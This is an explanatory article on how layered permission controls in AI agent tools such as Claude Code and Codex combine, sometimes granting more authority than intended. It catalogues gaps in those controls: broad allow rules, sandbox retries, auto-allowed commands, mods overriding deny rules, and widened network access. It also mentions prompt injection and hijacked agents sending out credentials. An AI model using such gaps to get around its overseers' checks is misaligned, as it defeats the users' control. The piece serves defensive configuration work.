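# How Layered Permission Settings in AI Agent Tools Combine into Unintended Authority

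## Permission settings in agent tools and the authority they add up to

An AI agent tool is software in which a language model acts on a computer by calling tools that run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files, fetch web pages and query online services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples, both mainly for programmers. These products offer several kinds of permission control, which apply at the same time. A developer might, on different days, let the tool edit files without asking, approve a few commands in advance and stay signed in to a cloud account. The agent's effective permissions are everything it can do under the combined settings, credentials and defaults. They can exceed what anyone meant to allow, even when every choice was sensible on its own.

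### From a request to an action

A language model on its own only writes text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness passes a request to the model, performs any actions the model's answer calls for, reports the results to the model, and repeats until the job is finished. Each action the model requests is a tool call. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness decides which actions to perform, so in practice the decision belongs to whoever configured it.

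Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the model needs to run the test suite. Several controls can prevent this. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view. If the tool is available, a program supplied by the user may inspect the call and reject it. A written rule may also block the call or require the user's approval. If no rule applies, the session's mode determines whether the call runs, waits for approval or fails. Once the command is running, the operating system can still block its access to a file or a network connection. Finally, a remote service can reject a request that has the wrong credentials.

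Text addressed to the model is not on that list. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so an instruction in a prompt affects what the model attempts but not what the program permits. A partial exception occurs when a second model reviews the agent's actions, because it also reads the conversation and treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block. Anthropic warns that this protection can be lost when the tool condenses a long conversation and drops the message containing the remark, and it recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

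Products differ in how many of these checkpoints they have. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, has the fewest checkpoints. It limits cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems.

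### The controls

A **permission mode** is a session-wide setting that determines which actions an agent can take without asking. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops to ask before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Other modes allow edits in the project folder without asking, restrict the agent to planning, refuse every action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, or skip nearly all prompts. In auto mode, most of the decisions are made by an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. Anthropic has made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions.

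**Allow, ask and deny rules** are written patterns that the program compares with each tool call. A matching allow rule lets the call run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. The allowlist is the set of commands, tools, paths and hosts that someone has approved in advance. In Claude Code, a star stands for any text, so `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that begins with "git log" (Bash is the shell tool). People write some rules deliberately and create others by answering prompts. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule for all later sessions in the same repository. An allowlist can therefore consist mostly of rules that people saved just to get rid of a prompt.

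A **sandbox** is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network that a command and any programs it starts can reach. Codex uses one by default, allowing writes only in the workspace and blocking network access, while Claude Code users have to turn it on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why to restrict both files and network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while the built-in file tools follow the permission rules.

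A **hook** is a user-supplied program that runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call, and can block or approve that call. In Claude Code, hooks and local tool servers (add-on programs that supply extra tools) run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

**Managed settings** are imposed by an organisation's administrator, and users normally cannot override them. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code describes a managed deny rule as absolute, but warns that users can widen the sandbox's read limits because of how those limits merge across levels. Two restrictions that the same administrator places on the same file can therefore differ in strength.

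**Inherited credentials** are login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens that were on the user's account before the agent. They are not really a setting, but the agent may find them because it usually runs under that account. Anthropic states that the default sandbox still lets commands read credential files and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so users must name the files and variables to protect. They can also have the tool show commands a placeholder and substitute the real secret only when it is sent to approved hosts. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available during setup but removed before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

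### Reach, prompts and who answers

UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, reduce the subject to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In Codex, the sandbox mode controls what the agent can touch, and the approval policy controls when it must ask. Codex also has a reviewer setting that controls whether the user or an automated reviewer answers the request.

An agent that never asks for approval can still have limited access. OpenAI documents one combination for unattended runs in which Codex never requests approval and can only read files, and another with no approvals and no sandbox. Switching from the user to the automated reviewer doesn't change the sandbox boundary. The reviewer sees only actions that already needed approval, and work inside the sandbox continues without review.

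The separation is less clean in the products than on the slides. According to UT Austin's table, an allow rule in Claude Code only skips the prompt. OpenAI's *Rules* defines "allow" in Codex as running the matching command outside the sandbox without prompting, so a single line changes both what the command can reach and whether the agent asks first. OpenAI uses such rules for its own engineers, with narrow patterns such as the commands that list or view code-change requests. The difference hardly matters for a narrow, read-only command but matters a great deal for a broad pattern, and the word "allow" doesn't indicate that the command will run outside the sandbox.

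### Effective permissions

What an agent can do depends on how its settings combine, so deleting or adding one setting may change nothing. *Aletheia* (2026), a system for testing whether a coding agent's permissions are minimal, has to account for directory permissions that can preserve access to a file after someone has deleted the file's own permission. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex ignores its newer permission profiles if an older sandbox setting appears in any configuration file it loads, unless an administrator has restricted which profiles users may choose.

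OpenAI uses the phrase "effective profile" for the result of merging layers. If the organisation's configuration adds one project folder to a profile and the user's adds another, the effective profile includes both. This is close to the idea of effective permissions but narrower, since a profile covers only the file and network access of local commands, not the accounts the agent can reach with its credentials.

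The underlying problem predates language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the file's access list, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Agent tools raise the same problem. For example, Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to the tool's own settings files because, Anthropic explains, a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions.

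### The "python" rule

A developer who runs Python scripts all day gets tired of approving them and adds the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every shell command that starts with "python". The developer wants to stop prompts for routine scripts, but the rule checks only the first word of the command, so it allows any Python program, including one that reads and deletes files, opens network connections or starts other programs. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic calls such rules, which are common, "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command.

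Without a sandbox, the rule therefore permits anything the user's account can do. A deny rule for a secret file does not stop a script from reading it, since Anthropic states that file rules do not apply to scripts that open files themselves.

With the sandbox on at its default settings, the same program can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. It can still read most of the computer, including credential files. The list of approved network hosts starts empty, and in Manual mode a connection to a new host needs the user's approval.

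The "python" allow rule can also let commands run outside the sandbox, which someone reading the rule would be unlikely to guess. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a matching allow rule also approves the retry. Sandboxed commands mostly run without prompts by default, so when the sandbox is on, the rule saves few prompts inside it, and its main remaining effect is to let Python commands run outside it. A separate setting turns these retries off.

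| Claude Code setup | Who approves a Python command | What the program can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, no rule, no sandbox | The user, at a prompt | Everything the user's account can |
| Manual mode, rule, no sandbox | Nobody; the rule suffices | Everything the user's account can |
| Manual mode, rule, default sandbox | Nobody; the rule also covers a retry outside the sandbox | Limited writing, wide reading, approved hosts; on a retry, everything the account can |
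| Manual mode, rule, sandbox with retries off | Nobody | Limited writing, wide reading, approved hosts |
| Auto mode, rule, no sandbox | The automated reviewer; the tool sets the rule aside | Everything the user's account can, if the reviewer approves |

The last row is a deliberate exception. When the user enters auto mode, Claude Code drops allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary programs, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. It restores the rules when the user leaves the mode, and the line in the settings file stays the same throughout.

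### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The "python" rule violates least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong, and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact. The last reason is the most relevant to layered settings.

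The principle is harder to follow with an agent than with a payroll program because it requires knowing what the task needs. A user who hands over an open-ended job may learn which commands it involves only when the permission prompts appear. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles explains part of the trouble. They expected users to make errors whenever they had to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. The developer was thinking of "my scripts" but had to write a rule about "commands that begin with this word". Saltzer and Schroeder did not consider their principles absolute, but they saw a violation as a symptom that called for careful review.

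A second classic idea concerns whose authority a program is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, lost its billing records. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

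A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, misuses authority it holds on another's behalf. Hardy insisted that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the separate permission for statistics. The compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. Tymshare tried a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, and would not have had one.

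Agent tools mostly work the older way, in which a rule authorises a pattern and a model separately supplies a command that fits it. They also combine more sources of authority than the compiler did. An agent can hold its user's credentials and the grants in several settings files while it acts on text from web pages, project files and other agents, all of which Joshi counts as untrusted input. If hostile instructions hidden in that text steer the agent (an attack called prompt injection), it uses the user's authority to do what the attacker wants. The analogy with Hardy's compiler is limited, because the compiler did what an outsider asked, whereas a model can choose a harmful action by itself.

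### Kinds of evidence

Vendors' documentation is the most detailed source on how settings combine, but it describes intended behaviour for a particular version. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off. Software can also fall short of its design. Joshi checked the agent tool he had built against 30 requirements of his own and found that it met 11 and failed 14, with 5 untested. The failures included the item on modes and precedence (the order that decides which setting applies), whose core requirement is that the program decide refusals first. This is one builder's assessment of his own tool, though any bias would probably have favoured a better score.

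Formal analysis can calculate exactly what a set of rules permits, provided the mathematical model includes the parts of the system that matter. Surveys of real settings files establish which broad grants people make, but seldom whether any harm followed. Experiments provide the best evidence on whether a prompt or an automated reviewer stops a dangerous command, because researchers plant the dangerous commands and therefore know which ones they are, though the setting is artificial. Incident reports show that a combination has caused trouble at least once, but not how often this happens. Studies of interfaces address what users could have known about the agent's authority when they granted it.

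## Claude Code's documented rules for combining its permission layers

When the model in Claude Code proposes a tool call, the program checks its controls in a fixed order until one of them decides the outcome. Some of the results aren't what a user would expect, particularly when the sandbox is on. Anthropic documents the behaviour for versions up to 2.1.292 and marks changes by version number, without dates. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) appeared on 26 August, so versions in the 2.1.280s and 2.1.290s date from autumn 2026.

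### The decision order

Claude Code first runs any hook that the user has set to trigger before tool calls. If the hook blocks the call, an allow rule cannot override the block. If the hook approves the call, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules, so the approval only skips prompts that no written rule requires. A team can therefore allow every shell command and have a hook reject the few it wants to stop, as Anthropic suggests.

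Claude Code checks the written rules next, in the order deny, ask, allow. The first match decides, however general or specific the rule is. Suppose a developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists what is in storage. Claude Code blocks the listing because it reaches the deny rule first, although most people would read the pair as blocking everything on AWS except listing. An ask rule beats a more specific allow rule in the same way. Joshi made this refusals-first ordering a core requirement for his own harness. Its advantage is that anyone who reads a deny rule knows that no allow rule elsewhere makes an exception to it. The drawback is that, to permit the listing, the developer has to replace the broad deny rule with several narrower ones.

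Deny rules for files can have exceptions, but only inside the deny list itself. In an example from Anthropic, `Read(*.env)` blocks reading all files ending in ".env", which often hold passwords, and `Read(!sample.env)` then exempts one of them. An exception must come after the rule it modifies and affects only rules from the same source, so a project's settings cannot use one to weaken an administrator's rule.

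If no deny or ask rule matches, the allow rules and the permission mode determine whether a call is approved. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, written for developers who build their own agents on the same software, puts the mode before the allow rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* puts the allow rules first when it describes auto mode. In most modes the order has no effect, because approval at either step is enough. It matters in auto mode because the automated reviewer can refuse a call, and a call that an allow rule has already approved never reaches the reviewer. Claude Code therefore sets aside the broadest allow rules when auto mode starts.

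The `allowed_tools` list approves tools in advance but doesn't block the others, which the permission mode handles. A developer might therefore misread `allowed_tools=["Read"]` as limiting an agent to reading. Anthropic warns that with this setting in bypassPermissions mode, which skips nearly all prompts, the agent can still edit files and run any shell command, because the mode approves the unlisted tools. The same list does limit the agent in dontAsk mode, which refuses every call that would otherwise prompt. A developer who needs bypassPermissions has to add deny rules to restrict the agent, since these apply in every mode.

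Ask rules still produce a prompt in bypassPermissions mode. In dontAsk mode, the session never waits for an answer, so an ask rule works as a deny rule. If a developer sets an ask rule to confirm every push to a shared repository, then reuses those settings for an unattended job in dontAsk mode, the job can't push at all.

The name acceptEdits is also a little misleading. The mode lets the agent edit files without asking, but it also approves common file commands, including those that move and delete files in the working directory. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who prefer to review changes afterwards in an editor or with `git diff`, which lists differences from the last saved version. That works well for edits to files already in the repository, but `git diff` won't show the loss of a file that nobody had added to the repository.

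### Rules from several settings files

Claude Code reads settings from five levels. Anthropic ranks managed settings highest, followed by command-line arguments, the developer's local settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the user's settings for all projects. When a setting can have only one value, such as the mode in which sessions start, Claude Code generally uses the value from the highest level that sets it.

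Claude Code combines permission rules differently, by pooling the rules from all levels and then checking deny rules first, ask rules second, and allow rules last. So if the user's own file denies a tool that the project's shared file allows, the denial holds, even though the project's file ranks higher. A project's denial likewise blocks a tool that the user has allowed. A project's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict, but its allow rules apply only after the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder.

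The program hasn't always matched this design. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.74 list a fix for a defect that had let users' allow rules override administrators' ask rules.

Administrators can tell Claude Code to ignore all permission rules outside managed settings. An example file from Anthropic does this, blocks reads of secret files, and turns off bypassPermissions mode. The setting is obviously meant to keep developers from allowing too much, but Anthropic's description says it discards users' ask and deny rules along with their allow rules. A developer who had denied access to a folder of private notes loses that protection unless the administrator adds an equivalent rule.

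Two managed policies on one machine can also protect less than an administrator expects. A company might install one through its device-management software and have Claude Code fetch another over the network, assuming both will apply. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses one source and ignores the others unless an administrator opts in to combining them.

### Prompts that disappear when the sandbox is on

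By default, shell commands that run inside the sandbox need no approval, which is called auto-allow. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives approval fatigue as a main reason, meaning that people who click "approve" all day pay less attention to what they approve. If the user sets the sandbox's boundary in advance, most of those clicks become unnecessary.

Auto-allow overrides an ask rule that covers the whole `Bash` tool. If a user puts `Bash` in the ask list, meaning "ask me before every shell command", and later turns on the sandbox for extra safety, the prompts stop for nearly every command that runs inside the sandbox, even though the user would expect to have both protections. Anthropic's explanation is that the sandbox boundary "substitutes for that whole-tool prompt". A rule about a specific command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still prompts.

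The distinction makes some sense. A rule covering the whole shell guards against what commands might do to the computer, and so does the sandbox. A rule about `git push` covers an action that changes a repository other people use, which limits on local files don't prevent. But a user who wrote the general rule to watch the agent work no longer sees the regular prompts once the sandbox is on, unless they turn auto-allow off. The general rule still applies to commands that run outside the sandbox. It also applies in plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes changes without making them.

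The documentation's treatment of ask rules that name a specific command has changed between editions. Anthropic earlier stated that ask rules applied only to commands that fell back to the regular permission process, with no exception for rules naming a command. Under that edition, a user with an ask rule for `git push` would have expected the command to run unprompted in the sandbox, but under the current edition it triggers a prompt.

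Auto-allow also lets sandboxed shell commands change files in the working directory without a prompt, even in Manual mode. A user could reasonably expect a prompt before any file change, because in Manual mode Claude Code asks before its editing tool changes a file. Anthropic explains that auto-allow works independently of the permission mode. The mode still governs the editing tool, but sandboxed commands run freely within the sandbox's limits. Whether the user has to approve a particular change can thus depend on which tool the model chooses.

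Anthropic recommends this pairing of Manual mode and auto-allow to people who want fewer prompts without an automated reviewer. It is a poor choice for someone who picked Manual mode to inspect each edit before it is made. If a user adds a folder outside the project for the agent to consult, sandboxed commands can also write to it by default. The sandbox protects Claude Code's own settings, as well as scripts in the working directory that run when a shell starts.

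The permission mode also affects the sandbox's network limits. Anthropic states that in bypassPermissions mode, the sandbox allows connections to hosts that aren't on the allowlist, and a command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it without a prompt. A user who switches from Manual mode, which prompts for new hosts, might expect the allowlist to hold and only the prompts about tool calls to disappear. Both limits weaken because they depend on asking the user, and bypassPermissions mode removes the prompts. One separate setting blocks every unlisted host in any mode, and another turns off retries outside the sandbox.

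Turning the sandbox on does not guarantee that it runs. If a required component is missing or the operating system isn't supported, as with native Windows, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. Auto-allow covers only sandboxed commands, so it does not approve these, but the user's allow rules still do. Organisations that depend on the sandbox can configure Claude Code not to start without it.

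### How permission rules alter the sandbox

Claude Code builds the sandbox's limits from both the sandbox settings and the permission rules, so a Read deny rule on a folder also stops sandboxed commands from reading it. But if a folder is listed only under the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, the built-in Read tool can still open its files because, as Anthropic notes, the sandbox limits only shell commands. A user who sets `denyRead` would probably expect it to hide the folder from the agent altogether. For a file the agent should never read, a Read deny rule is the better choice because it blocks both the Read tool and sandboxed commands.

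Rules for the web-fetch tool, which retrieves pages for the model, can also expand the network access of sandboxed shell commands. A user who wants the agent to consult a documentation site might allow `WebFetch(domain:example.com)`, expecting to approve only page fetches, but the rule also adds the domain to the hosts those commands can reach. The plain rule `WebFetch` is broader for page fetches but doesn't change which hosts the commands can reach.

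| Entry in the settings | Page fetches by the built-in tool | Connections by sandboxed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `WebFetch` | Any site, without a prompt | No change |
| Allow `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | That domain, without a prompt | That domain joins the allowlist |
| Allow `WebFetch(domain:*)` | Any site, without a prompt | Every domain joins the allowlist (since version 2.1.186) |
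| `example.com` in the sandbox's `allowedDomains` | No change | That domain joins the allowlist |

Approving a host for a shell command also approves it for page fetches. When a sandboxed command tries to reach a new host and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as a `WebFetch(domain:...)` rule, which also covers later fetches from that host. The shared list presumably saves users from naming each domain twice, but it treats two different permissions as one, because a shell command can send files out as well as retrieve pages. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave the computer. It recommends the plain `WebFetch` form for users who want to fetch from any domain without changing the sandbox.

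The sandbox resolves conflicts differently from the permission rules. When two of its read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies. A user can therefore block the whole home directory but allow the project folder inside it, which is the kind of exception the AWS developer couldn't have. Anthropic's documentation has changed here too. In the earlier version, an allowed path took precedence over a denied one, so a blocked "secrets" folder inside an allowed project would have been readable, whereas under the current rule it stays blocked.

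Claude Code merges the lists of paths in different settings files. If managed settings let commands write to `/opt/company-tools` and a user adds `~/.kube`, a folder that holds settings for managing servers, commands can write to both. An administrator might expect the managed list to be the complete list, since managed settings rank highest. Anthropic says merging lets users and projects extend a list without copying or replacing it. Administrators can lock the lists of readable paths and network domains, but most of the settings that loosen the sandbox, including the list of writable paths, have no such lock.

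On/off settings do follow the ranking, so the managed value wins. Since version 2.1.285, when an administrator turns off retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores any settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox. A developer's own user-level settings can still loosen it where no lock applies. This difference seems to reflect a judgement that a downloaded project deserves less trust than the developer who downloaded it.

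### Rules that miss their author's meaning

When a rule's scope is unclear, Claude Code generally interprets allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. It runs a line of chained shell commands without a prompt only if every command qualifies, and it blocks the whole line if any command matches a deny rule. The pattern `src/**` in an allow rule covers only the `src` folder at the top of the current directory, but in a deny rule it covers `src` folders at any depth. If a path is a symbolic link (an entry that points to another file), an allow rule must match both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

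This caution doesn't help when a rule refers to something other than what its author intended. A user might put the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` in the settings that apply to all projects, hoping to protect each project's "secrets" folder. The rule instead protects `~/.claude/secrets`, a location inside Claude Code's own settings folder where the user probably keeps nothing. Anthropic explains that a single leading slash anchors the path to a folder associated with the settings file, so the same rule in a project's shared settings file would protect that project's "secrets" folder. A path from the top of the disk needs two leading slashes.

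The notation comes from gitignore files, which list what the version-control program Git should skip, and in which a leading slash also means "starting from this folder". The sandbox's path settings use the ordinary convention, in which a single leading slash means the top of the disk. Two neighbouring entries in one settings file can therefore contain the same path but refer to different places.

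Another mistake leaves a rule with no effect. Claude Code checks file changes against Edit rules and file reads against Read rules. If a user tries to forbid writing in the "docs" folder with `Write(docs/**)`, after the tool that creates files, the program accepts the rule but never applies it. A path rule for the search tool Grep likewise doesn't keep searches out of a folder. The user has to write `Edit(docs/**)` to block changes or `Read(docs/**)` to block reading and searches. A rule with only the tool's name does work, which makes the error harder to suspect. Some projects also contain a file called .claudeignore, modeled on .gitignore, but Claude Code ignores it, and Anthropic tells users to move its entries into Read deny rules.

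Saved approvals can also cover more than the user had in mind. When a user approves a chain of commands with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, rather than one rule for the whole chain. After someone approves `git status && npm test`, which checks the state of the repository and then runs the tests, `npm test` runs unprompted in any later context. Claude Code saves the rules separately so that it can recognise a command whatever comes before it. Most users want this for a test suite, but a user who was thinking of the sequence as a whole has approved something wider.

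### What a deny rule on reading covers

Even a correctly written Read deny rule doesn't stop every program from reading a file, as the "python" example showed. The rule covers Claude Code's built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in a shell line, though a user would expect it to stop the agent from seeing the file at all. Rules that deny shell commands have a similar limit. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form of the command the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

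Claude Code judges a command by its text before the command runs, and the text doesn't show everything a program will do. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process, so they hold, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The documentation therefore recommends the sandbox to anyone who needs to keep a file closed to every command the agent runs.

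Turning on the sandbox strengthens existing Read deny rules, because they feed into the sandbox's limits, but it weakens a general ask rule for the shell, which stops prompting. For broader protection than rules on individual paths provide, a user can also turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the working directories. The built-in file tools then refuse such reads in every mode and, when the sandbox is on, the setting also blocks shell commands from accessing most of the user's home directory.

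### Hooks and mods

Hooks are programs that Claude Code starts separately, and their approvals cannot override a deny or ask rule. Mods, a newer kind of extension, can have more power. Anthropic defines a mod as a plugin that registers functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process. After the ordinary hooks have run, a mod can return its own decision on whether a tool call may proceed.

Whether a deny rule holds against a mod depends on the account and the machine. If the machine has managed settings, or the session uses a login from a Team or Enterprise plan, a mod by default cannot approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked. Ask rules still prompt. An organisation can change the outcome for deny rules. Where neither condition holds, as on a typical personal account, the mod's approval can override the deny rule, the hook and the prompt. Anthropic's statement that no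 other level can override a denial covers only settings files and command-line arguments, and Anthropic treats mods separately.

Without managed settings on the machine, the guarantee depends on the login the session uses. If a developer has signed in with an Enterprise account but starts a session with an API key, a credential for usage-based billing, that session doesn't count as using the Enterprise login, and the weaker guarantee applies.

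On this difference, Anthropic refers users to its guidance on deciding whether to trust a mod. A likely reason for the difference is that on a personal account the same person wrote the deny rule and installed the mod, so the later choice can take precedence. In an organisation, the rule may have been written by an administrator who never agreed to the mod. The argument is weaker for users who wrote a deny rule months earlier and don't know that a plugin can override it.

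The effect of a hook's or mod's approval also depends on the permission mode. In plan mode, neither a hook nor a mod can approve a file edit or any other call that isn't read-only. In dontAsk mode, a mod can approve a call that only the mode would block. In auto mode, a call that a mod approves usually runs without going to the automated reviewer. Since version 2.1.292, a mod's approval doesn't skip the prompt for a tool that requires the user's own answer, whatever the setup. According to recent release notes from Anthropic, tool calls that a mod makes itself raise no permission prompt, even where the user has written an ask rule.

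## How Codex and other agent tools combine sandbox, approval and rule settings

Claude Code relies mainly on permission modes and written rules, and its sandbox is optional. Codex starts from the sandbox mode and the approval policy. UT Austin calls these "two orthogonal knobs", meaning that a user can change one without changing the other. Codex's command rules are an exception to that separation.

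### Sandbox mode and approval policy

Codex has three sandbox modes. In `read-only` mode, it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write` mode, it can also edit files and run commands in the workspace, which includes the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the file and network limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that the limits apply to Codex's built-in file operations and to the programs it starts, such as package managers and test runners. In Claude Code, the sandbox doesn't cover built-in file operations.

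The two main approval policies are `on-request`, under which Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and `never`, under which it doesn't ask. A third, `granular`, keeps some kinds of prompt and turns off others. According to OpenAI, when a prompt is turned off, Codex automatically rejects the requests that would have triggered it rather than approving them. A user who sets `skill_approval = false` to avoid interruptions from skill scripts (scripts packaged with instructions for the agent) therefore blocks every such script that needs approval.

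| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does without asking | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Reads files and answers questions | It asks before edits, commands and network use |
| `read-only` | `never` | Reads files | It can't ask, so it stays within the limit |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Reads files; edits and runs commands in the workspace | It asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
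| `workspace-write` | `never` | The same | It can't ask, so it stays within the limit |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Edits any file, runs any command, uses the network | There is no sandbox limit |

OpenAI lists all of these combinations except `workspace-write` with `never`, which follows from its statement that `never` works in every sandbox mode.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to repair a failing test, and the repair needs a package from the internet. The approval setting is `never` throughout. In a read-only sandbox, Codex can explain the fault but can't change the code. In a writable workspace, it can edit the code and run the tests but can't download the package. With full access, it can download the package and edit any file on the computer without asking. So `never` blocks any action that would need approval if there is a sandbox, but allows every action if there isn't one.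 Claude Code has a separate mode for each behavior, `dontAsk` for the first and `bypassPermissions` for the second.

Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) points out that users mostly can't rely on `on-request` to make Codex ask before risky actions when it has full access. Under `on-request`, Codex asks mainly when an action would cross the sandbox boundary or reach the network, and full access removes both limits. Some other prompts remain, such as those that a command rule requires.

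Many people never see the two settings by name, because they choose from a menu. OpenAI's *权限*, a guide to the permission modes written partly in Chinese, shows that the entry "Ask for approval" sets the sandbox to `workspace-write`, the policy to `on-request` and the reviewer to the user. Another entry sends the requests to an automated reviewer instead. Someone who edits the configuration by hand can combine that reviewer with the `never` policy, but the reviewer then has nothing to review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

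Until August 2026, Codex had an approval policy called `untrusted`, which let commands known to be safe run and asked about the rest. Version 0.149.0 removed it. Crosley found that a session configured with the old value stops with an error, which alerts users that they have a choice to make. The recommended replacement, `on-request`, isn't equivalent. In a writable workspace, `untrusted` asked before any command that could change something, while `on-request` lets the command run if it stays inside the sandbox. Crosley suggests command rules for users who want the old prompts back, though OpenAI documents those rules only for commands that run outside the sandbox.

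### Allow rules that take a command out of the sandbox

A Codex command rule gives the opening words of a command and one of three decisions. `forbidden` blocks the command, `prompt` asks each time, and `allow` runs the command outside the sandbox without asking. If a rule omits the decision, Codex assumes `allow`. So a rule that contains only the pattern `gh pr view` lets that command, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, run outside the sandbox.

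The command `git fetch`, which downloads other people's changes to a repository, needs approval in Codex's default sandbox because it uses the network. It also writes to the project's `.git` folder, which Codex keeps read-only even in a writable workspace. A developer who adds an allow rule to stop the approval prompts also removes the sandbox for that command. In Claude Code with the sandbox on, the same command starts inside the sandbox even with an allow rule and can run outside it only on a retry, as with the "python" rule.

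An advantage of OpenAI's design is that a user who needs one exception can make it for one command and leave the sandbox in place for all the others. OpenAI recommends this over widening access generally. The exception's safety depends on how narrow the rule's command pattern is. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff run Codex, gives an example rule for `kubectl`, a program for managing groups of servers. The rule allows three inspection commands, `get`, `describe` and `logs`, and doesn't cover the commands that change anything.

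When Codex asks to leave the sandbox, it may propose a rule with such a pattern, and OpenAI advises checking the pattern carefully before accepting it. If the user adds a command to the allowlist in the terminal interface, Codex saves the rule in the user's configuration, where it applies to later sessions in every project. Claude Code saves the equivalent approval for one repository.

When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision. It also splits a simple chain of commands and checks each one against the rules separately, so an allow rule for `git add` doesn't approve a second command joined to it. If a script uses more complicated shell features, Codex checks the script as a whole.

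### Network access and the filtering proxy

Codex blocks network access for local commands by default. A user can allow it with one setting and filter it with another. With the filter on, traffic must pass through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list. OpenAI documents how the two settings interact.

| Network access | Filtering proxy | What sandboxed commands can reach |
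|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No network |
| Off | On | No network; the proxy setting does nothing |
| On | Off | Any host, with no filtering |
| On | On, no hosts allowed | No external hosts |
| On | On, some hosts allowed | Those hosts, except any that a deny rule also matches |

The proxy setting alone doesn't grant network access, so commands stay offline if a user only turns on the proxy and allows `api.openai.com`. This mistake is harmless, and the user will soon notice it. A user who turns on network access and assumes that it includes filtering has given commands unrestricted outbound access. This mistake is easier to miss because everything the agent tries will appear to work.

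Codex deliberately separates network access from the proxy. In *feat: add network proxy feature flag*, the Codex developer viyatb-oai (2026) argued that enabling network access should not implicitly start the proxy, and that users of the older sandbox modes needed a place to turn the proxy on. The same four combinations of the two switches apply to the newer permission profiles.

The result is harder to see with profiles, because a profile has its own list of hosts. An example from July 2026 in OpenAI's documentation turns on network access, allows a few hosts and denies another, and describes the result as access only through the listed domain policy. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September, adds that a profile's domain rules apply only when the proxy feature is on. When that feature is off, a profile with network access turned on allows direct connections, and the list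 of hosts has no effect. The July documentation did mention in its settings table that enabling network access doesn't start the proxy, but a user who copied the example could easily have missed that.

Administrators have a separate network setting that starts the proxy even if the user hasn't switched it on. This setting doesn't turn on network access where the sandbox blocks it.

Codex can search the web even when its commands are offline. By default, it reads results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to hostile instructions on live pages. Switching the sandbox to full access changes that default to live results, so a user who chooses full access in order to edit files elsewhere on the computer also changes what text reaches the model. An administrator can restrict search to the index even in full-access sessions, as OpenAI does for its own staff.

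### Permission profiles and older sandbox settings

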